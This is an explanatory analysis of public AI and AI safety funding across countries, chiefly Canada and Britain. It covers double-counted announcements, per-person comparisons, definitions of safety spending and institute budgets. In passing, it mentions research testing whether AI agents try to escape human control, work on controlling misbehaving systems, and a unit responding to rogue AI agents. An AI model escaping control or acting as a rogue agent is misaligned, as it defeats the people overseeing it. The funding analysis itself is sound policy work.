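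The most common mistake with multi-year pledges is comparing them with another country's annual budget. Canada's C$2.7 billion pledge provides less per year than a country that spends C$600 million on AI annually, but its total looks more than four times as large.

Annual averages can also be misleading about when the money arrives. Canada's 2026 budget proposes an extra C$1 billion over six years for large research and innovation projects in AI and other sectors, according to Gowling WLG. That averages C$167 million a year, but the funding only starts in 2028–29, so projects receive none of it in the first two budget years. Budget years also start in different months: January in South Korea, April in Canada and the United Kingdom, July in Australia and October in the United States. "2026 spending" therefore doesn't cover the same months in every country.

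### Money announced twice

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays part of smaller companies' AI computing costs. It opened in March 2025 with C$300 million, and the June 2026 strategy added C$700 million. When the minister, Evan Solomon, announced the fund's next phase on 26 November, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reported the C$700 million as an addition, while BetaKit's report on the same announcement traced the increase to the June strategy. Both give the fund's size as C$1 billion, so there was only one increase, but adding up the year's announcements would count it twice.

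Deleting entries because their amounts match can remove real funding. The OECD lists up to C$700 million for Canada's AI Compute Challenge, which aims to draw private investment into data centres and is separate from the Access Fund. A safer method is to keep a running list by programme and count only the amount by which each announcement raises the programme's previous total. For the Access Fund, this gives C$300 million in March 2025, C$700 million in June 2026 and nothing in November.

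A headline figure can consist mostly of money that was already announced. Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025) reported the largest AI item in Canada's 2025 budget, at C$925.6 million. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that almost 90 per cent of that budget's direct AI funding was not new. About C$800 million had already appeared in an economic statement a year earlier (The Dais writes "$800 billion", an obvious slip), which leaves roughly C$100 million in new money. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) credits a single supercomputing programme to both the 2024 and the 2025 budgets, so adding up the budgets could easily count the programme twice.

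AI for All also refers to earlier money, including more than C$2 billion in existing compute investments. The Logic adds C$1.75 billion from the 2025 budget, meant to attract private investment in innovative companies of all kinds. Adding both amounts to Gowling WLG's total would give about C$6.5 billion, well over twice the size of the strategy.

### The United States and the United Kingdom compared

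Stanford HAI's records for 2013 to 2024 show how far these choices can change a result. The American total for all forms of funding in the data is $20.4 billion, about 13 times the British total of $1.6 billion. But grants make up more than three quarters of the American total, and the data include no British grants.

If we compare only contracts, the American total falls to $3.9 billion, about 2.4 times the British one. The United States has nearly five times as many people as Britain. Stanford HAI puts American contracts at about $1.17 million per 100,000 people, or $12 per person over the twelve years. Dividing the British total by 69 million people gives about $23 per person.

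| Public AI funding, 2013–2024 | United States | United Kingdom | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded forms | $20.4 billion | $1.6 billion (contracts only) | US, about 13 times |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $1.6 billion | US, about 2.4 times |
| Contracts per person | $12 | $23 | UK, about 2 times |
| Contracts as a share of 2024 GDP | 0.013 per cent | 0.044 per cent | UK, about 3 times |

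The British lead in the last two rows is also uncertain, because the British figures are mostly award ceilings while the American ones are obligations. If British public bodies spent less than about half of what the ceilings allowed, the United States would again be ahead per person, and nobody can check from the published records whether they did.

Military spending also complicates the comparison. American contracts and "other transaction agreements" come to about $14 per person, but without the Department of Defense's 73 per cent share the figure drops below $4. Stanford HAI's European breakdown has no separate category for defence, so we can't remove military spending from the British figure.

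The missing grants matter even more. American grants come to about $47 per person, which raises the US total for all forms of funding to $61 per person. To match that, Britain would need about $2.6 billion in AI grants over the twelve years, or roughly $220 million a year. That is quite plausible, since Britain's research councils each put at least a tenth of their research money into AI projects in 2019, according to the OECD. The gap per person is therefore probably far smaller than a factor of 13, and it's hard to say which country spent more per person.

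### Does Australia spend a fraction of what its peers do?

*Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that Australia commits only a fraction as much public money per person to AI infrastructure as Britain and Canada do. It attributes the comparison to unnamed researchers and advisory groups. In support, it cites more than C$2 billion for Canada and a "multi-billion-pound" computing programme for Britain, and describes Australia's direct investments only as "significantly smaller".

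National totals must be divided by population before they can be used to compare spending per person. Britain has about two and a half times Australia's population, and Canada has about one and a half times. Australia would therefore match Britain's spending per person if it spent about 40 per cent of the British total.

The table below lists some of the main sums announced for Canada, Britain and South Korea. An asterisk marks amounts with no clear spending period, which are spread over five years for comparison. The last row shows what Australia, with about 28 million people, would have to spend to match AI for All.

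| Programme | Total | Years | Type of money | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AI for All (Gowling WLG's total) | C$2.7 billion | Five, from 2026 | Commitment, including loans and equity | C$13 |
| Canada, earlier compute investments | More than C$2 billion | Several, from 2024 | Commitment | C$10* |
| Canada, stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Announced 2026 | Equity | C$8* |
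| UK, Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | – | Equity and grants | £1.45* |
| UK, AI contracts (Stanford HAI) | $454 million | 2024 | Award ceilings | $6.60 |
| South Korea, sovereign AI | $75 billion | Announced 2025 | Commitment | $290* |
| Australia, to match AI for All | C$1.8 billion | Five | Hypothetical | C$13 |

Australia would need to commit about C$365 million a year to match AI for All's annual funding of about C$13 per person. The claim is about infrastructure, and much of AI for All funds other things. But Canada's infrastructure funding, counting the earlier compute investments and the C$700 million for the Access Fund, also comes to about C$13 per person per year.

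The amount Australia would need to spend to match Canada per person depends heavily on which Canadian total we use. It is C$135 million a year if we count only The Executive Brief's C$1 billion, and about C$850 million if we add up all three Canadian rows. If Australia spent C$300 million a year, it would be spending more than twice as much per person as Canada on the first count and about a third as much on the second.

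The British rows cover the Sovereign AI Fund and one year of contracts. They leave out research grants and public supercomputers, so they are probably well below what the government spends. Adding the two rows into a single British figure would be misleading, because they measure different things and the fund may pay for some of the same contracts.

Canada, too, spends only a small fraction of South Korea's figure per person, but that figure, which comes from Chatham House, probably includes private money. A pledge may also never be carried out. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised C$15 billion in financing for data centres, which would have added about C$72 per person per year to Canada's figure in the table. The Logic reported in 2025 that the programme had never launched.

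Some of Canada's newer support is hard to put into a table. In the November 2026 budget, the government promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity, as BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* reports. It plans to use backstops, which are promises to cover certain losses, and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy capacity. A backstop may cost nothing or a great deal, depending on whether the project succeeds. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon said the government had not decided on the exact instruments. The terms of the Cohere stake are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the C$1.6 billion is a subsidy and how much is an investment that a private buyer would have made on the same terms.

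The claim about Australia is therefore only partly supported. Canada has plausibly committed more per person, because C$365 million a year would be a large sum for what International Business Times describes as "modest public grants". But the article doesn't show how big the gap is, and the British figures are too incomplete to support a ratio. Settling the question would require listing each government's programmes by the same rules, with loans, equity and research grants in separate columns.

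### Composite rankings

Many comparisons use a country's rank in an index instead of spending figures. To build an index, researchers collect dozens of indicators, convert each to a common scale such as 0 to 100, give each a weight and combine them into a single score.

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 195 countries. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Funding appears most directly under policy capacity, which partly concerns whether a government has assigned resources to its AI plans. If all 69 indicators counted equally, a government that went from the worst score to the best on one indicator would gain about 1.4 points out of 100. The actual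 weights may differ, but any single measure of funding is likely to have a small effect on the total.

Other pillars also depend on money, but much of it need not be public. The United States ranks first in the index, which Iida and colleagues attribute to its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure. A government can also score well on governance by passing good rules, which costs far less than a supercomputer.

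A change in rank can be even harder to interpret. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the 2025 edition, but Oxford Insights also changed what the index measures in that edition, from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida and colleagues say China's rise reflects growing evidence of its capabilities, and they think its true position is probably higher still, because outsiders have limited access to information. The rise therefore combines real progress, better evidence and a new method, and the ranking doesn't separate these or show how much more the Chinese government spent.

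Tortoise's Global AI Index also combines government strategy with other factors, such as talent, research and commercial activity. Singapore came third in the index's 2024 edition, and India came third in the Stanford ranking that India's technology minister cited at Davos. India has more than two hundred times as many people as Singapore, and their shared rank does not show how their budgets compare.

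A high score for strategy doesn't guarantee that a budget exists. Iida and colleagues report that more countries are adopting and carrying out AI strategies, but dedicated funding is still missing in many places.

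## What counts as AI safety funding and how much countries spend

Spending on AI safety is harder to compare than spending on AI in general because governments disagree about what counts as safety. A ministry can double its reported safety budget by relabelling its cyber defences as "AI security", even if it hires no new researchers. Both comparisons also have to account for differences in country size and for ministers announcing the same money twice.

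### Three definitions

A narrow definition covers work whose main purpose is to prevent severe harm from the most advanced AI. Examples are research on stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests of whether an AI agent tries to escape human control. This scope is close to that of the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which CSIS reads as limited to systems at or beyond the current state of the art.

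A middle definition adds technical standards, the evaluation of ordinary AI systems, and security. "Security" can mean protecting an AI system from people who want to steal or trick it, or protecting everything else from attackers who use AI. The second kind of protection costs much more, because it can cover hospitals, power grids and most of a country's computers.

A broad definition also includes ethics, fairness, privacy and what many governments call trustworthy AI. Under this definition, a study of whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men is safety research. Some people would also include research on how AI affects jobs.

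A single institute's work can fall under more than one definition. The UK's AI Security Institute lists research on cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (overseeing systems that may not) and autonomy, all of which fit the narrow definition. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads, which fit less well. The institute gives one budget figure for all this research, so even its funding can't be counted entirely as safety funding in the narrow sense.

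### The British Budget of October 2026, counted three ways

On 12 October 2026, the British government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Changing a law costs very little, so a funding table would not show the legislative changes even if they turned out to matter most.

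Larger sums followed later in the month. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and three other "AI security" items:

- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures
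- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, also lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute.

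| October 2026 Budget (£ million) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Biosecurity initiative | – | 165 | 165 |
| Vulnerability centre | – | 70 | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | – | 60 | 60 |
| AI Economics Institute | – | – | 23 |
| Total | 160 | 455 | 478 |

The middle total is almost three times the narrow one. The broad total is only slightly larger than the middle one, because the package contains little on ethics or fairness.

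Some of these choices are debatable. The National Agentic Security Unit will respond to incidents rather than do research, and without it the narrow total falls to £120 million. The medical countermeasures would help against a natural epidemic as much as against a pathogen designed with AI, so a strict count would exclude them even from the middle total. techUK's figure for AI security is "£415m+", which equals the sum of the four Treasury items and so excludes the agentic unit.

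The Budget also promises £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. That probably includes the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding the two figures would count the £130 million twice. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits let researchers use the companies' models without paying, and may cost the companies much less than their stated value. They don't belong in a total of public funding because they are private support.

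### Hard cases

#### A regulator's staff

Canada's 2026 budget proposes C$176.3 million over five years, then C$29.3 million a year, for a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to Gowling WLG. The commission would oversee two bills introduced in June 2026. One would require social media and AI chatbot services to assess and reduce risks from harmful content and to label synthetic content. The other concerns privacy, including the use of personal information in automated systems.

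Hardly any of the commission's work fits the narrow definition. Under the middle definition, the staff who check chatbot companies' risk assessments might count, but those who handle complaints about data brokers would not. The broad definition would cover most of the work on AI and privacy, though much of the work on social media has little to do with AI. The budget gives one figure for the whole commission, so any split by definition would be a guess.

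The EU AI Office is also a regulator, but its AI safety unit evaluates general-purpose models for serious risks, which meets even the narrow definition. Regulators' spending therefore has to be classified by what their staff do. Excluding all regulators would leave out this unit, and including them all would count a lot of ordinary privacy enforcement as AI safety.

#### A supercomputer partly used for safety work

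The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing capacity in two national programmes, about 23 times the institute's annual budget. If all of that capacity counted as safety funding, it would be far larger than any other part of the British total. But researchers in many other fields share the machines.

A better method is to count the share of computing time that goes to safety work. Suppose a supercomputer costs £300 million to build, lasts five years and costs £20 million a year to run, for an annual cost of £80 million. If safety researchers use 5 per cent of the available hours, the safety funding is £4 million a year. If the institute pays for those hours from its own budget, there is nothing to add, because its budget already includes them. The institute doesn't give its actual share of the time, so this part of British safety funding remains unknown.

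#### Cyber defence

The case for counting cyber defence as AI safety funding is that advanced models can help attackers find weaknesses in software. If a government finds and repairs those weaknesses first, a model can do less damage even if its developer has not made it safer. In that sense, a vulnerability centre reduces harm from AI as directly as research on safeguards does.

The case against counting cyber defence as AI safety funding is that governments would pay for much of it anyway. Criminals broke into hospital computers long before they had language models, and fixing a weakness also stops attackers who don't use AI. The Cyber Shield also uses AI as a tool, which is different from making AI safe. A government could reasonably count the extra cost of AI-assisted attacks, but no budget lists it separately. Cyber defence is therefore best left out of the narrow total and shown as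 a separate item in the other totals, so that readers can subtract it.

#### LawZero

LawZero is a research organisation in Montréal founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes LawZero's aim as building a "scientist AI" that sets guardrails for AI agents. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a joint investment in LawZero, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

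LawZero's purpose fits the narrow definition, but its work is AI development, and it will presumably spend much of the money on the same kinds of engineers and chips as any other developer. Nearly every AI company describes its models as safe, so if building a model that is meant to be safe were enough to qualify, Canada could count its stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the model developer Cohere as safety funding.

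LawZero's system is supposed to restrain other AI systems, while Cohere sells models to businesses and governments, so LawZero probably belongs in the narrow total. It should be on a separate line, though, because it could change direction or produce a system whose main value is commercial. Gowling WLG's summary also doesn't specify whether the money is a grant or an equity stake, so its long-term cost is unclear.

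The German contribution belongs in Germany's total because Germany pays it. A table of where the money is spent would put both sums under Canada, roughly doubling the Canadian figure.

Canada's total depends heavily on whether LawZero is counted. Canada's 2026 pledges include C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, C$150 million for LawZero, C$176.3 million for the commission and C$6.2 million for participation in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. The total is C$50 million if only the institute counts, C$200 million with LawZero and about C$380 million with all four.

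### What the safety institutes receive

Most published comparisons avoid these arguments by covering only AI safety institutes. This makes spending easier to count, though the figures still need some adjustment.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would get £240 million from a £2 billion AI plan, which runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30 according to Highways Magazine. If the institute's share is spread over the same four years, it averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million the institute reports. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, lists both the £240 million and the £66 million a year, but they are probably mostly the same money.

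The October 2026 Budget then added £120 million but did not say over how many years. Spread over five years, this would raise the institute's annual funding to £90 million. If the institute has to spend it in the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, when the earlier plan ends, annual funding would be £106 million.

Canada's figure depends on whether two announcements refer to the same money. The 2024 federal budget gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the strategy of June 2026 also promises the institute C$50 million, but doesn't give a period or say whether the money is new. The institute's funding stays at C$10 million a year if the strategy repeats the earlier promise, but doubles to C$20 million while the two periods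 overlap if the money is new and also covers five years.

The same article's summary puts funding for Canada's three national AI institutes and the safety institute at more than C$200 million. Only C$50 million of this is for the safety institute, and another C$130 million is for turning research into commercial products, so calling the total safety funding would be seriously misleading.

In November 2025, the Australian government announced A$29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute, which was due to start work in early 2026. The announcement, as reported by the personal blog hey.paris, gave no spending period. The institute's job advertisements covered a very wide remit for that amount of money: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control, information integrity, and broader risks from the spread of general-purpose AI.

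In the table below, an asterisk again marks sums that have no clear spending period and so are spread over five years. Amounts per person are in US dollars, converted at rounded exchange rates. Money listed as "unknown" may be included in a host organisation's accounts, so "unknown" doesn't mean zero or secret.

| Body | Amount | Period | Per person per year | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
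| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Current annual budget | $1.25 | More than 100 technical staff | Tests advanced models, researches safeguards, makes grants, advises government |
| UK, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | $0.45* | – | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million, possibly C$100 million | 2024–2029; not stated for the 2026 sum | $0.17, possibly $0.34* | Unknown | Research, partly through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
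| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Not stated | $0.14* | Unknown | Plans to monitor and test AI and share information |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Develops evaluation methods and studies possible standards |
| South Korean AI safety institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Part of a government-funded electronics research institute |
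| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Setup grant, 2022 | $1.20* | Unknown | Tests AI, researches safe design and ways to trace AI content |
| France, AI evaluation programme | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Develops tests and runs regular evaluation campaigns |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the original network of institutes |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Setup funding, 2024 | $0.02* | About 50 planned for the safety unit in 2024 | Enforces the AI Act, prepares codes of practice, evaluates models |
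| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | Reported for 2024–25 and again in 2026 | $0.03 | Unknown | Tests models and develops standards |

Only the British figure is both recent and from the institute itself. The Singaporean and EU sums date from when those bodies were set up, so they aren't current budgets. The American figure for 2026 comes from the Mint column and exactly matches the 2024–25 figure, so the columnist may have repeated an old number.

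Britain spends about nine times as much on its institute as the United States spends on its own, or about 40 times as much per person. It spends about seven times as much per person as Canada on the lower count of Canadian spending, and less than four times as much on the higher one. Both ratios would rise once the British institute starts to receive the extra £120 million.

Singapore appears to match Britain's spending per person, but its grant of S$50 million over five years is about $7 million a year, less than a tenth of the British budget. The grant dates from 2022, before any AI safety institutes existed, and paid for a centre with a broader purpose.

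### Why these budgets aren't like for like

An institute that tests models needs highly paid engineers, secure computers and a lot of computing time. It also needs developers to give it access to models before release, which never appears in a government's accounts. A grant-making body can be very small, since most of its money goes to researchers elsewhere. Standards work consists mainly of meetings and drafting, and companies can do much of it. CSIS reported in 2024 that more than 200 organisations had joined a consortium around the American institute and were expected to help write its guidance. Enforcement needs lawyers and investigators, and a regulator can't easily drop its legal duties when money is short.

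Suppose three governments each spend $20 million on their institutes. The first passes $16 million on to universities and employs 20 people to choose the projects. The second spends everything on engineers and computing time. The third spends half on inspectors who enforce an AI law and the rest on writing codes of practice. Only the second could test several new models in depth, and only the third could order a company to change one. Even with twice the budget, the first government couldn't test a model before release.

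Most institutes combine several of these jobs. CSIS sorted the plans of the network's members into nine functions, including research, testing, standards and the formation of research consortia. Most members planned to do seven of them. The other two were encouraging innovation and investigating breaches of the law, and only the EU AI Office had the job of investigating. This overlap is useful for cooperation, but the budgets still aren't comparable, because a country can list a function and spend almost nothing on it.

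The British institute makes grants as well as doing its own research. According to a UK government press release, it runs a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. None of this money pays for the institute's own testing.

Where a safety body is housed also affects how large its budget looks. The British institute is part of a government department, the Japanese one is part of a technology promotion agency, and the Singaporean centre is at Nanyang Technological University. A host may pay for offices, administration or senior researchers from its own budget. A new institute without a host has to buy or arrange these itself, so its budget may look larger even if it does the same amount of safety work.

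The EU AI Office is the hardest to compare. Its €46.5 million came from existing budgets and can't be counted as money for model testing, because much of the Office's work is enforcing the AI Act, which covers far more than frontier AI. The EU's member states may also fund safety work of their own. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from 2024, argued that the Office wasn't really a safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. That criticism concerns the Office's first months and may no longer apply.

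### Money outside the institutes

The Alignment Project is an international grant fund led by the UK AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In 2025, BetaKit reported that the fund totalled C$29 million. The funders included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the cloud company Amazon Web Services and the Safe AI Fund, a venture capital firm. Canada contributed C$1 million, about 3 per cent of the total, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

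Researchers can receive grants, computing time or venture capital for commercial applications. BetaKit reports grant funding of C$1.8 million (about £1 million). This is probably the maximum per project, because as a total it would be only about 6 per cent of the fund.

The Alignment Project's total of C$29 million is a little over £15 million. It is probably largely the same money as the more than £15 million in grants that Britain's AI Security Institute says it can "mobilize". Some of it comes from companies, so the whole sum doesn't belong in a table of public funding. Canada's C$1 million contribution comes from the Canadian institute's own budget. A researcher who adds the project's total to the budgets of both institutes would count that C$1 million twice, and possibly much of the British contribution as well.

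University research is probably the largest gap in counts of AI safety funding. Research councils pay for work on robustness, fairness and the inner workings of AI models, but they rarely label it as safety research. The OECD's published total from its project database doesn't separate out safety either. Canada's June 2026 strategy, for example, funds about 70 more research appointments under a national programme for AI professors. Some of these professors may work on safety, but most probably won't.

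Governments can also cooperate without spending much. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries' institutes to exchange information on frontier risks, work on common standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. It mentions no new funding. If British engineers test a model and share the results, Canada gets some of the benefit of Britain's £66 million budget. Canada also intends to explore a new international body, possibly called a Technology Stability Board, to assess advanced models and coordinate responses to new risks. A country that uses such arrangements to avoid repeating an ally's work may appear, in a table of national budgets, to neglect safety.

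### Comparisons published in 2024

Three organisations compared the institutes' budgets in the second half of 2024, when most of the institutes were less than a year old. The Centre for Future Generations, then called the International Center for Future Generations, listed these sums:

- United Kingdom: £100 million
- EU AI Office: €46.5 million
- Canada: C$50 million
- Singapore: $37 million
- United States: $10 million

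It described the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as unclear.

These figures cover different periods. The American $10 million was for one year and the Canadian sum for five. The British £100 million was an initial investment, and the government also promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding until 2030, according to the text of the brief. The table entry reads "funding secured until 2030", which makes the £100 million appear to cover six years, at about £17 million a year. CSIS's figure for the same institute is about three times that, at about £50 million a year.

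In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used these numbers to argue that the United States was falling behind. Its article, *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, compared the total funding each government had announced, and the United States came last. The article acknowledged that American funding would be "middling at best" if converted to annual amounts. The group assumed that the EU's funding covered five years, which comes to about $10 million a year. If the Canadian and Singaporean funding also covered five years, each would come to about $7 million a year. The United States would then be roughly level with the EU, ahead of Canada and Singapore, and far behind only Britain.

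The group's second argument doesn't depend on annual amounts. It pointed out that the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with a safety institute, so its safety budget is especially small relative to its AI industry. A country can spend more on safety than its peers and still spend too little for the size of its industry.

CSIS compared annual budgets that autumn and reached a less alarming conclusion. It found that most institutes had around $10 million a year and that the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. Britain's was the outlier, with about $65 million. CSIS also expected the American position to improve, because the US government had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the institute and for other work on AI research, standards and testing.

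Two years later, Britain is even further ahead. Its institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its annual budget has grown from about £50 million to £66 million, with another £120 million to come. If Mint's figure is right, the American institute still has $10 million a year, so the extra money either never arrived or went to other work. Australia, which hadn't said in 2024 whether it would set up an institute, has announced a budget for one.

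The institutes also account for a smaller share of the total than they used to. Canada's pledge to LawZero is three times the C$50 million that its strategy promised the national institute. Germany, which isn't in the network, has pledged LawZero more than twice the EU AI Office's setup funding. In Britain, the new agentic unit has its own £40 million. Comparing only institutes was a reasonable shortcut in 2024, but today it would leave out most of Canada's narrow safety funding and all of Germany's contribution to LawZero.

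## What a funding level says about a government's priorities

Ministers often present spending as proof that they take an issue seriously. In 2026 the Canadian government added C$500 million to a C$200 million programme that helps regional businesses adopt AI. Eleanor Olszewski, one of the ministers responsible, called the increase "indicative of this government's commitment" but would not speculate on whether the programme could last, according to BetaKit's *PrairiesCan minister says new regional funding shows Canada’s commitment to AI*.

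### When spending is good evidence

Economists call an action a "costly signal" if it is worth the price only to someone who means it. Suppose two governments are each considering a $100 million supercomputer, which one values at $150 million and the other at $20 million. Announcing it costs almost nothing and brings good headlines, so both announce it, and outsiders can't tell which one cares. Only the government that values the machine at $150 million will pay for it.

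Actual spending is better evidence of a government's priorities than an announcement, and a multi-year budget passed by the legislature is better evidence than a one-year grant. The multi-year budget uses money that other ministries wanted, and withdrawing it requires a public decision, whereas a one-year grant can run out without one. But the British and Canadian parliaments vote on most spending one year at a time, so the later years of a plan are closer to a promise than to approved spending.

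Funding shows a government's priorities only if that same government bears the cost. Ministers give up very little when they announce a budget that will mostly be paid out after the next election. Spending on a project also shows only that the government wanted something from it, which may have been jobs in a particular region more than AI.

### Britain's computing programme

In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. It would be "exascale", meaning it could do at least a billion billion calculations per second. The government also promised £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) mentions an earlier promise of £900 million for the two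 together.

The new Labour government shelved all £1.3 billion in August 2024. Its technology department said the Conservatives had never put the money in the department's budget, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The announcement had cost the Conservatives little, but Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

Another £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead because the government had already funded and distributed it (City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*). In the same month, the same ministers dropped the part of the programme that had no budget. This fits the theory well, though it is only one case, and money is hard to take back once it has gone out.

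The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later told a parliamentary committee that he had cut nothing, because the programme "did not exist in the first place". Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that he saw three options: take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on as if it existed, or ask the Treasury for it. The Conservatives said officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both accounts could be true, since one year's underspend wouldn't pay for a multi-year project. Kyle's refusal to cut other programmes probably shows his priorities better than the original announcement showed his predecessors'.

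In June 2025, the UK government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, according to its press release *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Edinburgh's share was £50 million smaller than before, but the new total of up to £1.75 billion was well above the £1.3 billion that Labour had shelved.

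The funded part was delivered first. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only about 400 AI chips were available in July 2024, for early users of the Dawn machine in Cambridge. When the AI Research Resource launched a year later, its two main machines had 5,448 chips (Isambard-AI in Bristol) and 1,024 chips (Dawn). Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the cost of this stage at £250 million, somewhat less than the government's earlier figure. He also reports that a government-commissioned evaluation called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities.

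By late April 2026, the expansion had not yet increased the number of chips. In January, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) had promised £36 million of extra capacity at Cambridge by the spring, so that part was not necessarily late. Other countries kept building supercomputers. According to Salmon, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking in the year to November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Because computers age quickly, repeated spending is better evidence of a lasting priority than a single large purchase.

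Slow payments can reflect practical limits as well as a lack of political interest. Builders started work on the national supercomputer at Edinburgh in June 2026, and it should be ready around spring 2028, according to LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer*. The purchasing process began only at the end of July, and EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, expects a winning bidder in early 2027. EPCC is also increasing the computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts.

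Headline spending totals for new supercomputers also leave out closures. Britain's public research funder decided to shut the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls the decision inexplicable.

### Canada's computing money

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion AI package in April 2024, including C$2 billion for computing. According to MobileSyrup, the government later set aside up to C$1 billion of the computing money for public infrastructure and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. Most of the remaining C$700 million was meant to attract private investment in data centres.

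The Logic (2024) reported that the budget scheduled C$1.6 billion of the AI money, two thirds of the package, for the financial years 2027–28 and 2028–29. Those years fall after the next federal election, which was due by October 2025. Low spending in the first few years was therefore planned and doesn't show that the government broke its promise. But the plan left most of the spending to whoever won the election, so it was a weak signal of the government's own priorities.

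The Government of Canada opened applications for the public supercomputer on 15 April 2026, two years after announcing it. Mondaq's *Canada Launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) puts the funding at up to C$890 million over seven years, with significant services expected within 18 months of a signed agreement. Even if the government had signed an agreement on 1 June, the day applications closed, those services would not have been due until December 2027.

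Most of the computing money in the 2025 budget dated from 2024, as Signal49's *The Future is Now* also notes. Yet in a Senate of Canada exchange, a senator described the C$2 billion from 2024 as "followed by another $1 billion" and asked how much of the 2024 money the government had used.

The AI Compute Access Fund's first awards came in May 2026, 14 months after the fund opened, and totalled C$66 million for 44 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI to transform industries* (2026). On 26 November, the minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$52 million for another 45 companies, bringing the total to C$118 million. That is 39 per cent of the fund's original C$300 million and 12 per cent of the C$1 billion it has had since the June top-up. The payments so far are presumably lower still, because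 the fund covers a share of computing costs that companies have not yet incurred.

Solomon told BetaKit that the government had expected a couple of hundred requests and received 1,500, so weak demand doesn't explain the pace. The 89 awards average C$1.3 million. Funding all 1,500 requests at that average would cost about C$2 billion, twice the size of the enlarged fund, though many of them may not have been eligible.

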